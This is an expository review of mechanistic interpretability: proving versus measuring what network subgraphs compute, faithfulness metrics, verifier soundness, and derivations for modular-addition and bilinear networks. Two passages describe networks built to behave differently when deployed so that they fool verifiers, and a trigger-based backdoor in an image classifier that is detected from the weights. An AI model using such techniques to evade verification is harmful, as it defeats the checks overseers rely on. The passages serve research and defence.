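# Proof and Measurement in Establishing What a Neural Network Subgraph Computes

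## Subgraphs, claims about them, and kinds of support

A neural network is a function built from multiplication by stored numbers called weights, addition, and a few nonlinear steps in between. A training program adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. Nobody decides beforehand what a particular weight is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those mechanisms. Its practitioners break a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what a part does, and check it.

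Researchers can check a claim about what a subgraph computes by proof or by measurement. With the weights, they can sometimes prove that the claim holds for every input in some region. Otherwise, they run the subgraph on chosen inputs, or modify it, and measure the result. In either case, the published claim may be "this part of the network computes the larger of two numbers", and a reader cannot tell from that sentence alone whether it was proved or measured, or how many inputs it covers.

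### Networks as graphs

A computation graph represents a network as nodes, which perform computations, and edges, which carry results from one node to another. The researcher decides what counts as a node. It may be a single neuron, an attention head or a convolution filter, depending on the architecture and the level of detail wanted (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*). A subgraph, which most of the literature calls a circuit, is a chosen set of these nodes and edges, treated as computing a function of its own. A person or a search algorithm proposes circuits, since training does not mark them off from the rest of the network.

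The most common nonlinear step in small examples is the ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy network with three ReLUs. The first computes f = ReLU(x1 − x2). The other two compute ReLU(−2f) and ReLU(f), and the output is ReLU(−2f) + 2·ReLU(f). For the input (2, 1), f is 1, the other two ReLUs give 0 and 1, and the output is 2. We can also work out the output for every input from the weights, without running the network. Since f is never negative, ReLU(−2f) is always zero and ReLU(f) equals f, so the network computes 2·ReLU(x1 − x2).

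A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. It also contains attention heads, which move information from one position to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head's work separates into two parts that researchers can study independently. One product of weight matrices determines which tokens the head attends to, meaning how much each earlier token contributes, and another determines what the head copies from them.

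Researchers test whether a component matters by patching it, which means overwriting its activation (the value it outputs on a given input) while the network runs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), one first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. One then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation replaced by the saved value, and checks how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. A shift towards "Paris" means that the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. This experiment doesn't detect components that respond identically to both prompts, such as any that register that the text is English.

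Patching from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching the other way tests whether the behaviour needs it. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, disabling one changes nothing, even though both are part of the mechanism. Ablation is a blunter method than patching because it replaces the activation with zero or with its mean over a dataset.

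### What a claim is about

Suppose that a network contains a subgraph with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, that computes

g(x1, x2) = 0.99·x2 + ReLU(1.02·x1 − 0.98·x2).

This nearly computes max(x1, x2), the larger of the two inputs, and the error can be calculated. Someone might want to know at least three different things about g, and papers often conflate them.

One claim is that g, on its own inputs, returns the larger number to within some stated error. This claim is only about the function itself, not the rest of the network.

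Another kind of claim is that the function has some property, such as monotonicity, which here means that raising x1 never lowers g. Many functions share this property, so it narrows down the function much less. But it may be all a user needs, and it can be provable even when nobody can say what the function is. For example, the output of the toy network of Isac and colleagues can never fall to −1 for inputs between 1 and 2, because it is a sum of non-negative terms with positive weights. Proving this doesn't require working out the formula.

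Another claim is that the subgraph accounts for the behaviour of the whole network, meaning that the network uses g to pick the larger of two numbers. This could be false even if everything said about g in isolation were true. The network might feed g values outside the range from 0 to 1, or make no use of its output. It might also contain a backup for g. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", which do little in normal operation but take over part of the work when a researcher disables the head that usually does it.

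Faithfulness is how closely a subgraph, or a description of it, matches what the full network does. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the subgraph and compare the output with the full network's. Hadad and colleagues write the ablated network's output as f_C(x | rest = α), where C is the subgraph, x is the input and α is the set of values at which the experimenter fixes all other components. The subgraph has no defined output until α is chosen, and different choices give different functions.

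Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the patching methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They also found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such differences, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method. Scores differ partly because ablating with a mean removes only the information that varies across the dataset and leaves constant information, such as general grammar, in place. With zero ablation, the circuit would have to supply that information too.

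A description can also match a subgraph's outputs without matching its intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement on outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for a description whose intermediate stages correspond to the network's activations. For example, a subgraph could compute max(x1, x2) by comparing the inputs and keeping the larger, or by computing (x1 + x2 + |x1 − x2|)/2. A proof that the subgraph returns the maximum supports both descriptions equally.

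### How many inputs a claim covers

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The paper studies how the model completes prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the expected next word is "Mary". The claim "the circuit completes these prompts as GPT-2 small does" has at least three readings.

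As a statement about every input, the claim must specify a region, such as all prompts built from a fixed set of templates and names, and a tolerance δ. It then says that the circuit's output is within δ of the network's on every prompt in the region. In the notation of Hadad and colleagues, ‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for all z in the region, where f_G is the full network. A single prompt on which the difference exceeds δ refutes the claim. The claim concerns agreement with the network, not correctness. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-2 small got 79.7% of such prompts right, so a circuit that matched it on all of them would also have to reproduce its mistakes.

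If the sentence is a statement about an average, it requires a distribution over prompts and means either that agreement is high on average or that exact agreement has high probability. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, choose the probability version because they consider agreement on every input "much too strong in practice". Either version allows exceptions without specifying which prompts produce them.

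A circuit's average faithfulness can depend on how the average is calculated. Faithfulness here is commonly the share of the network's margin that the circuit recovers, where the margin is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Suppose the network's margin is 2 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. The circuit is off by half on each prompt, so its mean error is 50%. Adding up the margins first gives 4 for both the circuit and the network, a perfect result. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) sets out both formulas, and both are in use.

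The last reading covers only the tested prompts, on which the circuit's output was close to the network's. It is the most secure of the three readings and the least informative, since extending it to other prompts takes a further argument, usually a statistical one. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that patching results are not evidence about behaviour outside the prompt distribution used. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows how much a circuit's faithfulness score can depend on the prompts, by scoring circuits on task variants that were not used to select them. One circuit, found automatically on two-person prompts, scored 0.07 on those prompts, 0.29 on a variant in another domain and −0.62 on three-person prompts.

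The scope of a claim, in any of these three readings, does not determine whether its support is a proof or a measurement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves, for small transformers, that the expected score over a stated distribution is at least some number b. Palumbo and colleagues instead estimate their probabilities from test data. Many papers make claims about every input after testing only a sample. These claims are conjectures, though some are good ones.

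### Soundness, certificates and bounds

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and tries to determine whether the property holds throughout the region. It can answer true, false or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true.

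A program can have either property without the other. One that always answers "unknown" is sound but not complete. Szász and colleagues observe that a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, because it will never find a counterexample where none exists. It is not sound, since it may miss one that does exist. Ordinary testing works this way.

Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute bounds guaranteed to enclose every value the network could produce. If everything within the bounds satisfies the property, the network does too. If the bounds are too wide, the verifier cannot decide. *FAME* (2026) describes the resulting "don't know" state, in which a statement is valid but the verifier cannot prove it. A failed proof attempt is therefore not evidence that the property is false.

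Soundness also applies only to a particular object, which for nearly all verifiers is the network as a function on real numbers. Computers use rounded arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0 or 1 depending on which operation is done first. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences to behave differently when deployed than they would in exact arithmetic, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. This is a serious problem when someone wants to deceive the verifier, but probably a minor one for a small subgraph whose proven margin is far larger than any rounding error.

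A certificate is a checkable proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated region, or that an average over a stated distribution is at least a stated value. Certificates are useful because verifiers are large, heavily optimised programs that may contain bugs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that the verifier can write out its proof and a separate, much simpler program, called a proof checker, can check it. Only the checker then has to be trustworthy. When a property fails, one offending input is enough to show it, and anybody can confirm this by running the network on that input.

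A certificate often gives a certified bound, which is a proven limit on an error or a score. The bound can be far from the true value, so it should not be read as an estimate. In the toy network above, "the output stays above −1" is a correct certified bound, though the actual minimum is 0. For averages, there is a trade-off between the length of the proof and how close the bound is to the true value, and Gross and colleagues describe the two extremes. An empty proof shows that accuracy is at least zero, while running the model on every possible input is a very long proof that gives the exact accuracy.

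### Why known weights still call for experiments

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" because its researchers have the complete specification of what they study. They can compute the output for any input, repeat any experiment perfectly, and intervene anywhere to any precision. Unlike physicists, who look for mathematics to describe what they observe, they start from the mathematics and observe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute this partly to the need to discover the quantities in which a network's behaviour makes sense, which are generally not individual neurons or weights.

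The other part is the amount of computation required. Once the weights are known, computing the output for one input takes little work, but establishing what is true of all inputs can take far more. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) remarks that this is so even though the operations involved are simple. Each ReLU is either on or off, depending on the input. Fifty ReLUs allow up to 2^50 combinations, about 10^15, and an exact argument may have to deal with a large part of them. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Short proofs that no violation exists may not always be available either. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), a way of always producing them would settle a major open problem in complexity theory, and may be impossible.

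These statements are about the worst case. In the toy network, the signs of the weights decided everything, so no combinations had to be tried, and other well-structured subgraphs can be similarly easy to analyze. Brute force is also feasible when the set of possible inputs is small enough. Gross and colleagues could run their model on every sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, about 16.8 million sequences, though four was the longest length they found feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, so researchers can only test a sample.

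## Deriving a closed form for a small component

A closed form is an explicit formula for a component's output, such as 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) for the toy network with three ReLUs, rather than a table of observed inputs and outputs. Published formulas rest on very different evidence, so it helps to grade them by how well they are supported.

An exact identity equals the component's output on every input, because it follows from the weights by algebra. A formula with a certified error can differ from the output, but a proof bounds the difference throughout a stated region of inputs. A fitted formula agrees with the output on the inputs tested. The usual evidence for it is R², the share of the output's variation that the formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match. Fitted formulas can be extremely accurate, but an R² of 0.99 does not limit the error on any particular input.

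Consider again the two-input example:

g(x1, x2) = 0.99·x2 + ReLU(1.02·x1 − 0.98·x2).

Since a + ReLU(b) is always the larger of a and a + b, g equals max(0.99·x2, 1.02·x1 + 0.01·x2). This formula is exact for all real inputs, but it is hardly an improvement on the weights themselves. Most people would prefer max(x1, x2), which is simpler but slightly wrong, and a short proof determines how large the error is.

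### The two-input example, region by region

A ReLU network divides its input space into convex polytopes and computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each, as Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recall in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. The only ReLU in g is on when 1.02·x1 > 0.98·x2, or roughly when x1 > 0.961·x2, so g has two linear regions separated by a line.

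The function max(x1, x2) also has a crease, along x1 = x2. The two lines cut the unit square into three triangles that meet at (0,0). Inside each triangle, g and the maximum are both affine, so their difference is affine too.

| Triangle | ReLU | g | max | Error, g − max | Error at the corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ x2 | on | 1.02·x1 + 0.01·x2 | x1 | 0.02·x1 + 0.01·x2 | (0,0): 0; (1,0): 0.02; (1,1): 0.03 |
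| 0.961·x2 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 | on | 1.02·x1 + 0.01·x2 | x2 | 1.02·x1 − 0.99·x2 | (0,0): 0; (1,1): 0.03; (0.961,1): −0.01 |
| x1 ≤ 0.961·x2 | off | 0.99·x2 | x2 | −0.01·x2 | (0,0): 0; (0.961,1): −0.01; (0,1): −0.01 |

Checking the error at the corners is enough, because every point of a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners, and an affine function's value there is the same weighted average of its corner values. The error on a triangle therefore lies between its smallest and largest corner values. Five evaluations prove that g is at most 0.03 above the true maximum and at most 0.01 below it everywhere on the square.

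This bound is also tight, since g(1,1) is exactly 1.03. Random testing would probably have given a smaller figure. The error exceeds 0.029 only in a region near (1,1) covering about 1/600 of the square, so 100 random test points would miss it more than 80% of the time. A difference of 0.001 matters little here, but a tester could not know that in advance.

The proof covers only the unit square. Neither function has a constant term, so multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies the error by ten, and at (10,10) the error is 0.3. The method also requires listing every region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

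### Matrix products in attention-only transformers

A network with no nonlinear steps has no regions to list, because a stack of linear layers collapses into a single matrix, the product of the layers' matrices. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this to show how much nonlinearity adds to a network's description. Describing k linear layers of size m × m takes only m² numbers, while describing the same layers with ReLUs in between takes k·m².

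More of a transformer can be collapsed than its usual description suggests. Elhage and colleagues showed this for models that have attention heads but no MLP layers, the other main building block (a matrix, a nonlinear function, and another matrix). Such a model begins with an embedding matrix W_E, which turns each token into a vector, and ends with an unembedding matrix W_U, which turns a vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. With no layers in between, the whole model is the product W_U·W_E, a table with one row and one column per token. At best, training can make this model predict the next token from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack".

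One attention layer adds one term per head. Elhage and colleagues derive the terms by writing the model as a product of its layers and multiplying it out, which gives a sum over paths from input to output. The direct path still contributes W_U·W_E. A head with value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O contributes W_U·W_O·W_V·W_E. This is another token-by-token table, and each entry is how much attending to one token changes the score of another. A further table, built from the head's query and key matrices, holds an attention score for every pair of tokens.

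The remaining nonlinear step is the softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If these weights are held fixed at their values for a given text, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The decomposition is exact for the model that Elhage and colleagues analyse, but they simplified that model by leaving out layer normalization. This rescaling step can be merged into the neighbouring weights except for a factor that varies with the input.

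The tables show patterns of three tokens, made up of an earlier token, the present token and a next token that becomes more likely. One can also deduce errors from the form of the tables, because a head's effect is the product of two factors. One factor depends on the earlier and present tokens, and the other depends on the earlier and next tokens. If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their models.

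An exact identity can still be too large to be a useful description. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is known, but the tables are far too large for anyone to hold in mind.

Summarizing a head's table reintroduces uncertainty that the algebra removed. Many heads seem to copy, meaning they raise the score of whatever token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues counted these heads using the eigenvalues of each head's table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. But the 2 × 2 table with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, even though its first token lowers its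 own score by 1. Elhage and colleagues are aware of such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

The later paper *Beyond Components* (2025) extends the matrix form by folding the constant terms into enlarged matrices and treating the two halves of an MLP layer in the same way as attention heads. The nonlinear function between the halves remains an obstacle.

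### Bilinear layers

One way around the obstacle is to build MLP layers with a nonlinearity that is easier to analyze. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two linear functions of the input, so a unit with weight vectors w and v outputs (w·x)(v·x). Every output of the layer is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, which equals xᵀQx for a symmetric matrix Q computed from the weights alone.

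Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, break Q up into its eigenvectors v1, v2, … and eigenvalues λ1, λ2, …, which gives

xᵀQx = λ1·(v1·x)² + λ2·(v2·x)² + …

This is an exact identity, and the terms don't interact. In the simplest case, the output is the product x1·x2, the matrix Q has eigenvalues ½ and −½, and the identity is x1·x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)².

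Pearce and colleagues tried the method on a published puzzle, in which solvers had to work out what rule a trained image classifier follows. The rule was to answer "true" for images of handwritten digits that resemble a particular target image or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector v was a picture of the target. The negative also counts because (v·x)² is large whether the input x matches v or its opposite. The method doesn't work on the original puzzle's network, which was not bilinear.

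There are usually hundreds of terms, of which people want to keep only a few. For digit recognition, keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. In language models of up to 16 layers, the single largest term had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the output it was meant to approximate, and with two terms the correlation was above 0.75 for most outputs. These results are empirical, but Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could prove bounds from the weights left out. A simple bound follows from the identity. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and of length 1, dropping terms changes the output by at most the largest dropped |λ| times the squared length of x. This bound may be too weak to use when the length of x is large or the eigenvalues shrink slowly.

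The choice of output is often empirical as well. In the language models, the outputs were features found by sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that express activations as sums of a few recurring directions. The formula for each feature's input is exact, but the list of features depends on the data used to find them.

Stacks of bilinear layers still compute polynomials, so whole networks can be compared algebraically. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) define a similarity score computed from the weights alone. It equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. They tested it on a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. Their image classifier labeled house numbers with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9 96% of the time, while its accuracy on clean test images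 stayed at 81%.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues measure how well a score separates the training checkpoints before the attack from those after it by subtracting the average similarity across the two groups from the average within them. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a gap of only 0.09. The score computed from the weights gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but an auditor could only do that after learning about the diamond. A weight-based score of exactly 1 proves that two networks are equivalent on every input. However, the score averages over random Gaussian inputs, so two networks that score 0.99 could still differ sharply on a few inputs.

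All this holds only for networks built to allow it. Most deployed language models use gated layers, in which one of the two factors first passes through a nonlinear function. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), gated layers have no equivalent representation, and a model must be trained from scratch to use bilinear layers instead. Bilinear layers seem to reduce performance only slightly, but this is disputed. Pearce and colleagues measured equal loss for equal training time and marginally worse loss for equal data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse in some scenarios, and proposes a substitute that keeps their weight structure.

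### How a ReLU layer adds numbers modulo 59

For an ordinary ReLU layer with hundreds of units, the most complete derivation so far concerns a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues opened this line of work in 2023 with *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. As Yip and colleagues recount it, they found that a one-layer transformer represents each number as an angle, and that its score for a candidate answer c is roughly proportional to

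cos(k(a + b − c)),

added up over a handful of frequencies k. This is largest when c is the right answer, since the cosine of 0 is 1. The mechanism acquired the name "clock" because it adds angles as one adds hours on a dial. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks do something else. The clock needs to multiply its inputs. The alternative needs only absolute values, which ReLUs supply easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It places a and b on a circle at the angles ka and kb, where k is a whole number times 2π/p, and then takes the midpoint between them:

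cos(k(a − b)/2) · (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies inside the circle, at half the angle the network needs, and its distance from the centre shrinks as a and b move apart. The MLP layer then has to double the angle, after which the score for c is |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)). Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every possible input. This proves that the layer doubles the angle in that network, but describes the layer only as a lookup table from inputs to outputs.

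Yip and colleagues set out to derive the doubling from the weights. Their main network has p = 59, attention fixed at ½ for both numbers, and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. It answers all 3,481 pairs correctly. It uses four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22, each times 2π/59), and almost every neuron responds mainly to one of them. Each neuron also has an input phase φ, which determines the angle it responds to most, and an output phase, which determines the answers it favours. The output phase turned out to be almost exactly twice the input phase. Up to scale, then, a neuron with phase φ adds this to the score of c:

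ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ).

The shrinking factor from the midpoint comes out in front of the sum as |cos(k(a − b)/2)|.

Suppose that the layer had a neuron at every phase from −π to π. The sum over neurons would become an integral over φ, and one can solve it by hand. Write θ for k(a + b)/2 + φ and d for k(a + b − c). The expression becomes ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − d), and the second factor expands into cos 2θ · cos d + sin 2θ · sin d. The sine part integrates to zero, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. In the cosine part, the ReLU is zero unless θ lies between −π/2 and π/2, so what remains is cos d times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ over that range. Since cos θ · cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), the integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3. Therefore

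∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)).

When cos(k(a − b)/2) is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre and the cosine inside the ReLU changes sign. Shifting θ by π reverses the sign change and leaves cos(2θ − d) unchanged, so the result is the same. The angle doubles because the output phase is doubled.

The real layer has a finite number of neurons, so it only approximates the integral. If we sort the neurons of one frequency by phase, each corresponds to a rectangle under the curve. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the neuron's weights. Adding up the rectangles' areas estimates the integral, a method known as numerical integration or quadrature.

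### Bounding the error of the rectangles

The rectangles suggest a way to prove a bound on the error. Call the curve h. For any a, b and c, the slope of h stays between −2 and 2, so h(x) is within 2·|x − φ| of h(φ). Integrating 2·|x − φ| across a neuron's rectangle bounds the error of that rectangle, and adding up these bounds gives a bound for the whole frequency. The bound doesn't depend on a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons covers all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer, in time linear in the number of neurons. Speed hardly matters for a network this small. Yip and colleagues want the short proof mainly because they follow Gross and colleagues in using proof length as a measure of understanding.

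ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the x/2 half integrates to zero. Relative error is undefined when the true value is zero, so the figures below are for the absolute-value half. They also allow for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phase. The errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more would be worthless, because guessing zero would do as well.

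| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Certified bound, in linear time | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The certified bounds are ten to sixteen times larger than the true errors. One reason is that a rectangle that is too tall often has a neighbour that is too short, and the proof adds up their errors even though they cancel in the network. Another is that the phases are unevenly spaced. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054, which implies about 116 neurons, but their standard deviation is 0.049, nearly what random phases would give. If 116 rectangles were equally wide and centred on their phases, the same argument would give a bound of 2π²/116, or 0.17, about a fifth of the integral's average size of 0.85. Yip and colleagues write that they don't know how to compute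 either effect efficiently, and present the gap as a part of the mechanism they don't yet understand.

The certificate covers an idealized layer, and two steps between it and the real network remained empirical. First, Yip and colleagues dropped the skip connection, which adds the MLP layer's input to its output, because its effect on the scores is small. In their other networks it mostly accounted for less than 3% of the variance. Second, they treated each neuron as if it had a single frequency. For most neurons in the main network, that frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the input and more than 98% in the output weights, but no proof bounds the effect of the remainder. The certificate therefore covers only part of the integral's fit to the trained layer, and the rest is empirical. The bound also doesn't prove that the network adds correctly, which was established separately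 by running it on all 3,481 pairs.

To check whether the main network was unusual, Yip and colleagues trained 150 more from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency at input and output, apart from neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. Of the 100 matching networks, 78 also showed a close relation between input and output phases at every frequency, with R² above 0.9. Only 54 passed the test for roughly even spacing, which required the average gap to exceed the standard deviation. The 100 networks have 358 frequencies in total, counting each network's separately. For 295 of these, all the measured errors were below 0.1, and the median certified bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the guess of zero. The integral therefore describes most networks trained this way, but a substantial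 minority depart from it in some respect.

### What the integral left out

The derivation predicts scores of the pizza form, |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)). When Yip and colleagues compared this formula with the network's actual scores, R² was 0.86. The clock formula, which lacks the first factor, fitted better, with an R² of 0.98, although this was supposed to be a pizza network. This happened even though the integral was correct and its error bound was valid.

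The part that the bound covers behaved as derived. For the contribution of the absolute-value half of the ReLUs alone, the pizza formula had an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the clock formula. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the neurons' second-largest frequency, which the idealization had discarded. This frequency is almost always twice the main one. For example, a neuron of frequency 12 also responds weakly to 24, and one of frequency 22 to 15, which is equivalent to 44 modulo 59. The phase of the second frequency is twice the main phase plus π.

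The x/2 half of the ReLU, which integrates to zero for the main frequency, does not do so here. The doubled frequency matches the doubled output phase, and the integral of their product adds a multiple of

−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c))

to the score. This helps where the pizza is weakest. When a and b sit on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre, cos(k(a − b)/2) is close to zero, and the pizza scores for all candidates nearly vanish. But then cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the extra term is positive and favours the right answer. When a and b are close together the pizza scores are at their strongest, and the extra term reduces them. The sum depends much less on a − b than the pizza formula does. In fact |cos u| equals 2/π + (4/3π)·cos 2u plus smaller terms, so subtracting the right multiple of cos 2u removes most of its variation and leaves something close to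 the clock formula. Across the retrained networks, about 84% of neurons had a second frequency of this kind.

The discarded few percent of each neuron's variance therefore changed the form of the answer, and a measurement on the full network exposed this. Higher-level descriptions may be less sensitive to such details. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the clock and the pizza as two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, for example, a frequency-15 neuron that responds strongly to some number a also responds strongly to a ± 4, because 59/15 is about 4.

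Yip and colleagues give conditions under which turning a sum over neurons into an integral could work for other layers too. The neurons must be orderable along a single variable, such as the phase. Each neuron's weight must be roughly proportional to the gap between its neighbours, and neighbouring neurons must respond similarly to every input. Someone must still find the variable and solve the integral. Yip and colleagues call the process highly labour-intensive and think it will need automated tools before it has any practical use.

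## Which properties can be proven: linearity, monotonicity, bounded slope and equivalence

Even without a usable formula for a subgraph, a researcher may be able to prove that it has a particular property. For ReLU networks, most properties people know how to prove concern slopes, the rates at which the output changes as each input rises. These slopes are constant within each linear region. The two-input example g has slopes (0, 0.99) where its ReLU is off and (1.02, 0.01) where it is on.

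A component is linear if its slopes are the same in every region, monotone if none of them is negative, and bounded in slope if none of them is large. Two components are equivalent if their difference has slope zero everywhere and value zero somewhere. Each property has a quick test that uses only the weights or rough bounds. These tests are sound but incomplete, so passing one proves the property, but failing one does not rule it out. Each property also has an exact test, which always gives the right answer but may have to check a large share of the regions.

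Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, relates the difficulty of exact tests to the form of the claim. Monotonicity and equivalence are claims about every input in which the weights appear only as constants, so one can write them as logical formulas about as long as the network, using only addition and comparison. One or two inputs can quickly refute a false claim of this kind, which places both problems in a class called coNP. For ReLU networks they are coNP-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems in the class, and no known method solves them quickly in every case.

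### Linearity

A component f is linear (strictly speaking, affine) on a region if f(x) = w·x + b for every x in the region, with the same vector w and number b throughout.

A quick test for linearity is interval arithmetic. It replaces each input with its range and computes lower and upper bounds on each ReLU's pre-activation, the number that enters it. If none of the resulting ranges includes both positive and negative numbers, no ReLU switches on or off, and the whole input region lies inside one linear region. The test takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

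The function g is linear on the box where x1 is between 0.6 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 0.6. There, 1.02·x1 is at least 0.612 and 0.98·x2 is at most 0.588, so the pre-activation is at least 0.024. The ReLU is therefore always on, and g equals 1.02·x1 + 0.01·x2 exactly. If x2 can go up to 0.65, the smallest pre-activation is −0.025 and the test fails, rightly in this case, because the box now contains a crease.

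The test can also fail on linear components. One cause is that interval arithmetic ignores how units are related. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, and a later unit receives their difference plus 0.5. The later unit always receives 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5.

The other cause is that units may switch without any effect on the output. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give the example

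2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which equals x everywhere although both units switch at zero. Even standard software gets this function wrong. PyTorch, a widely used library, takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, so it reports a slope of 2 at x = 0 where the true slope is 1.

With one hidden layer, an exact test for linearity still takes little compute. Each ReLU makes a crease where its pre-activation is zero, and creases can only cancel if they lie in the same place, so we can group the units by the position of their creases and check that the changes of slope in each group add up to zero. In the example above, one unit changes the slope by −1 and the other by +1 as x passes zero, so the changes cancel. This test doesn't work with two or more hidden layers, because the creases of later units bend wherever earlier units switch on or off. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and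 Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that for networks with three or more layers, counting the output layer, it is coNP-hard (at least as hard as anything in coNP) to decide whether a network computes a given function. The result holds for any function that a network of the same depth can compute, including every linear function.

### Monotonicity

In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) call a function partially monotonic in a chosen set of inputs if raising any of those inputs, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. The condition must hold throughout a stated box of input values. According to Wurm, regulators impose such requirements in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

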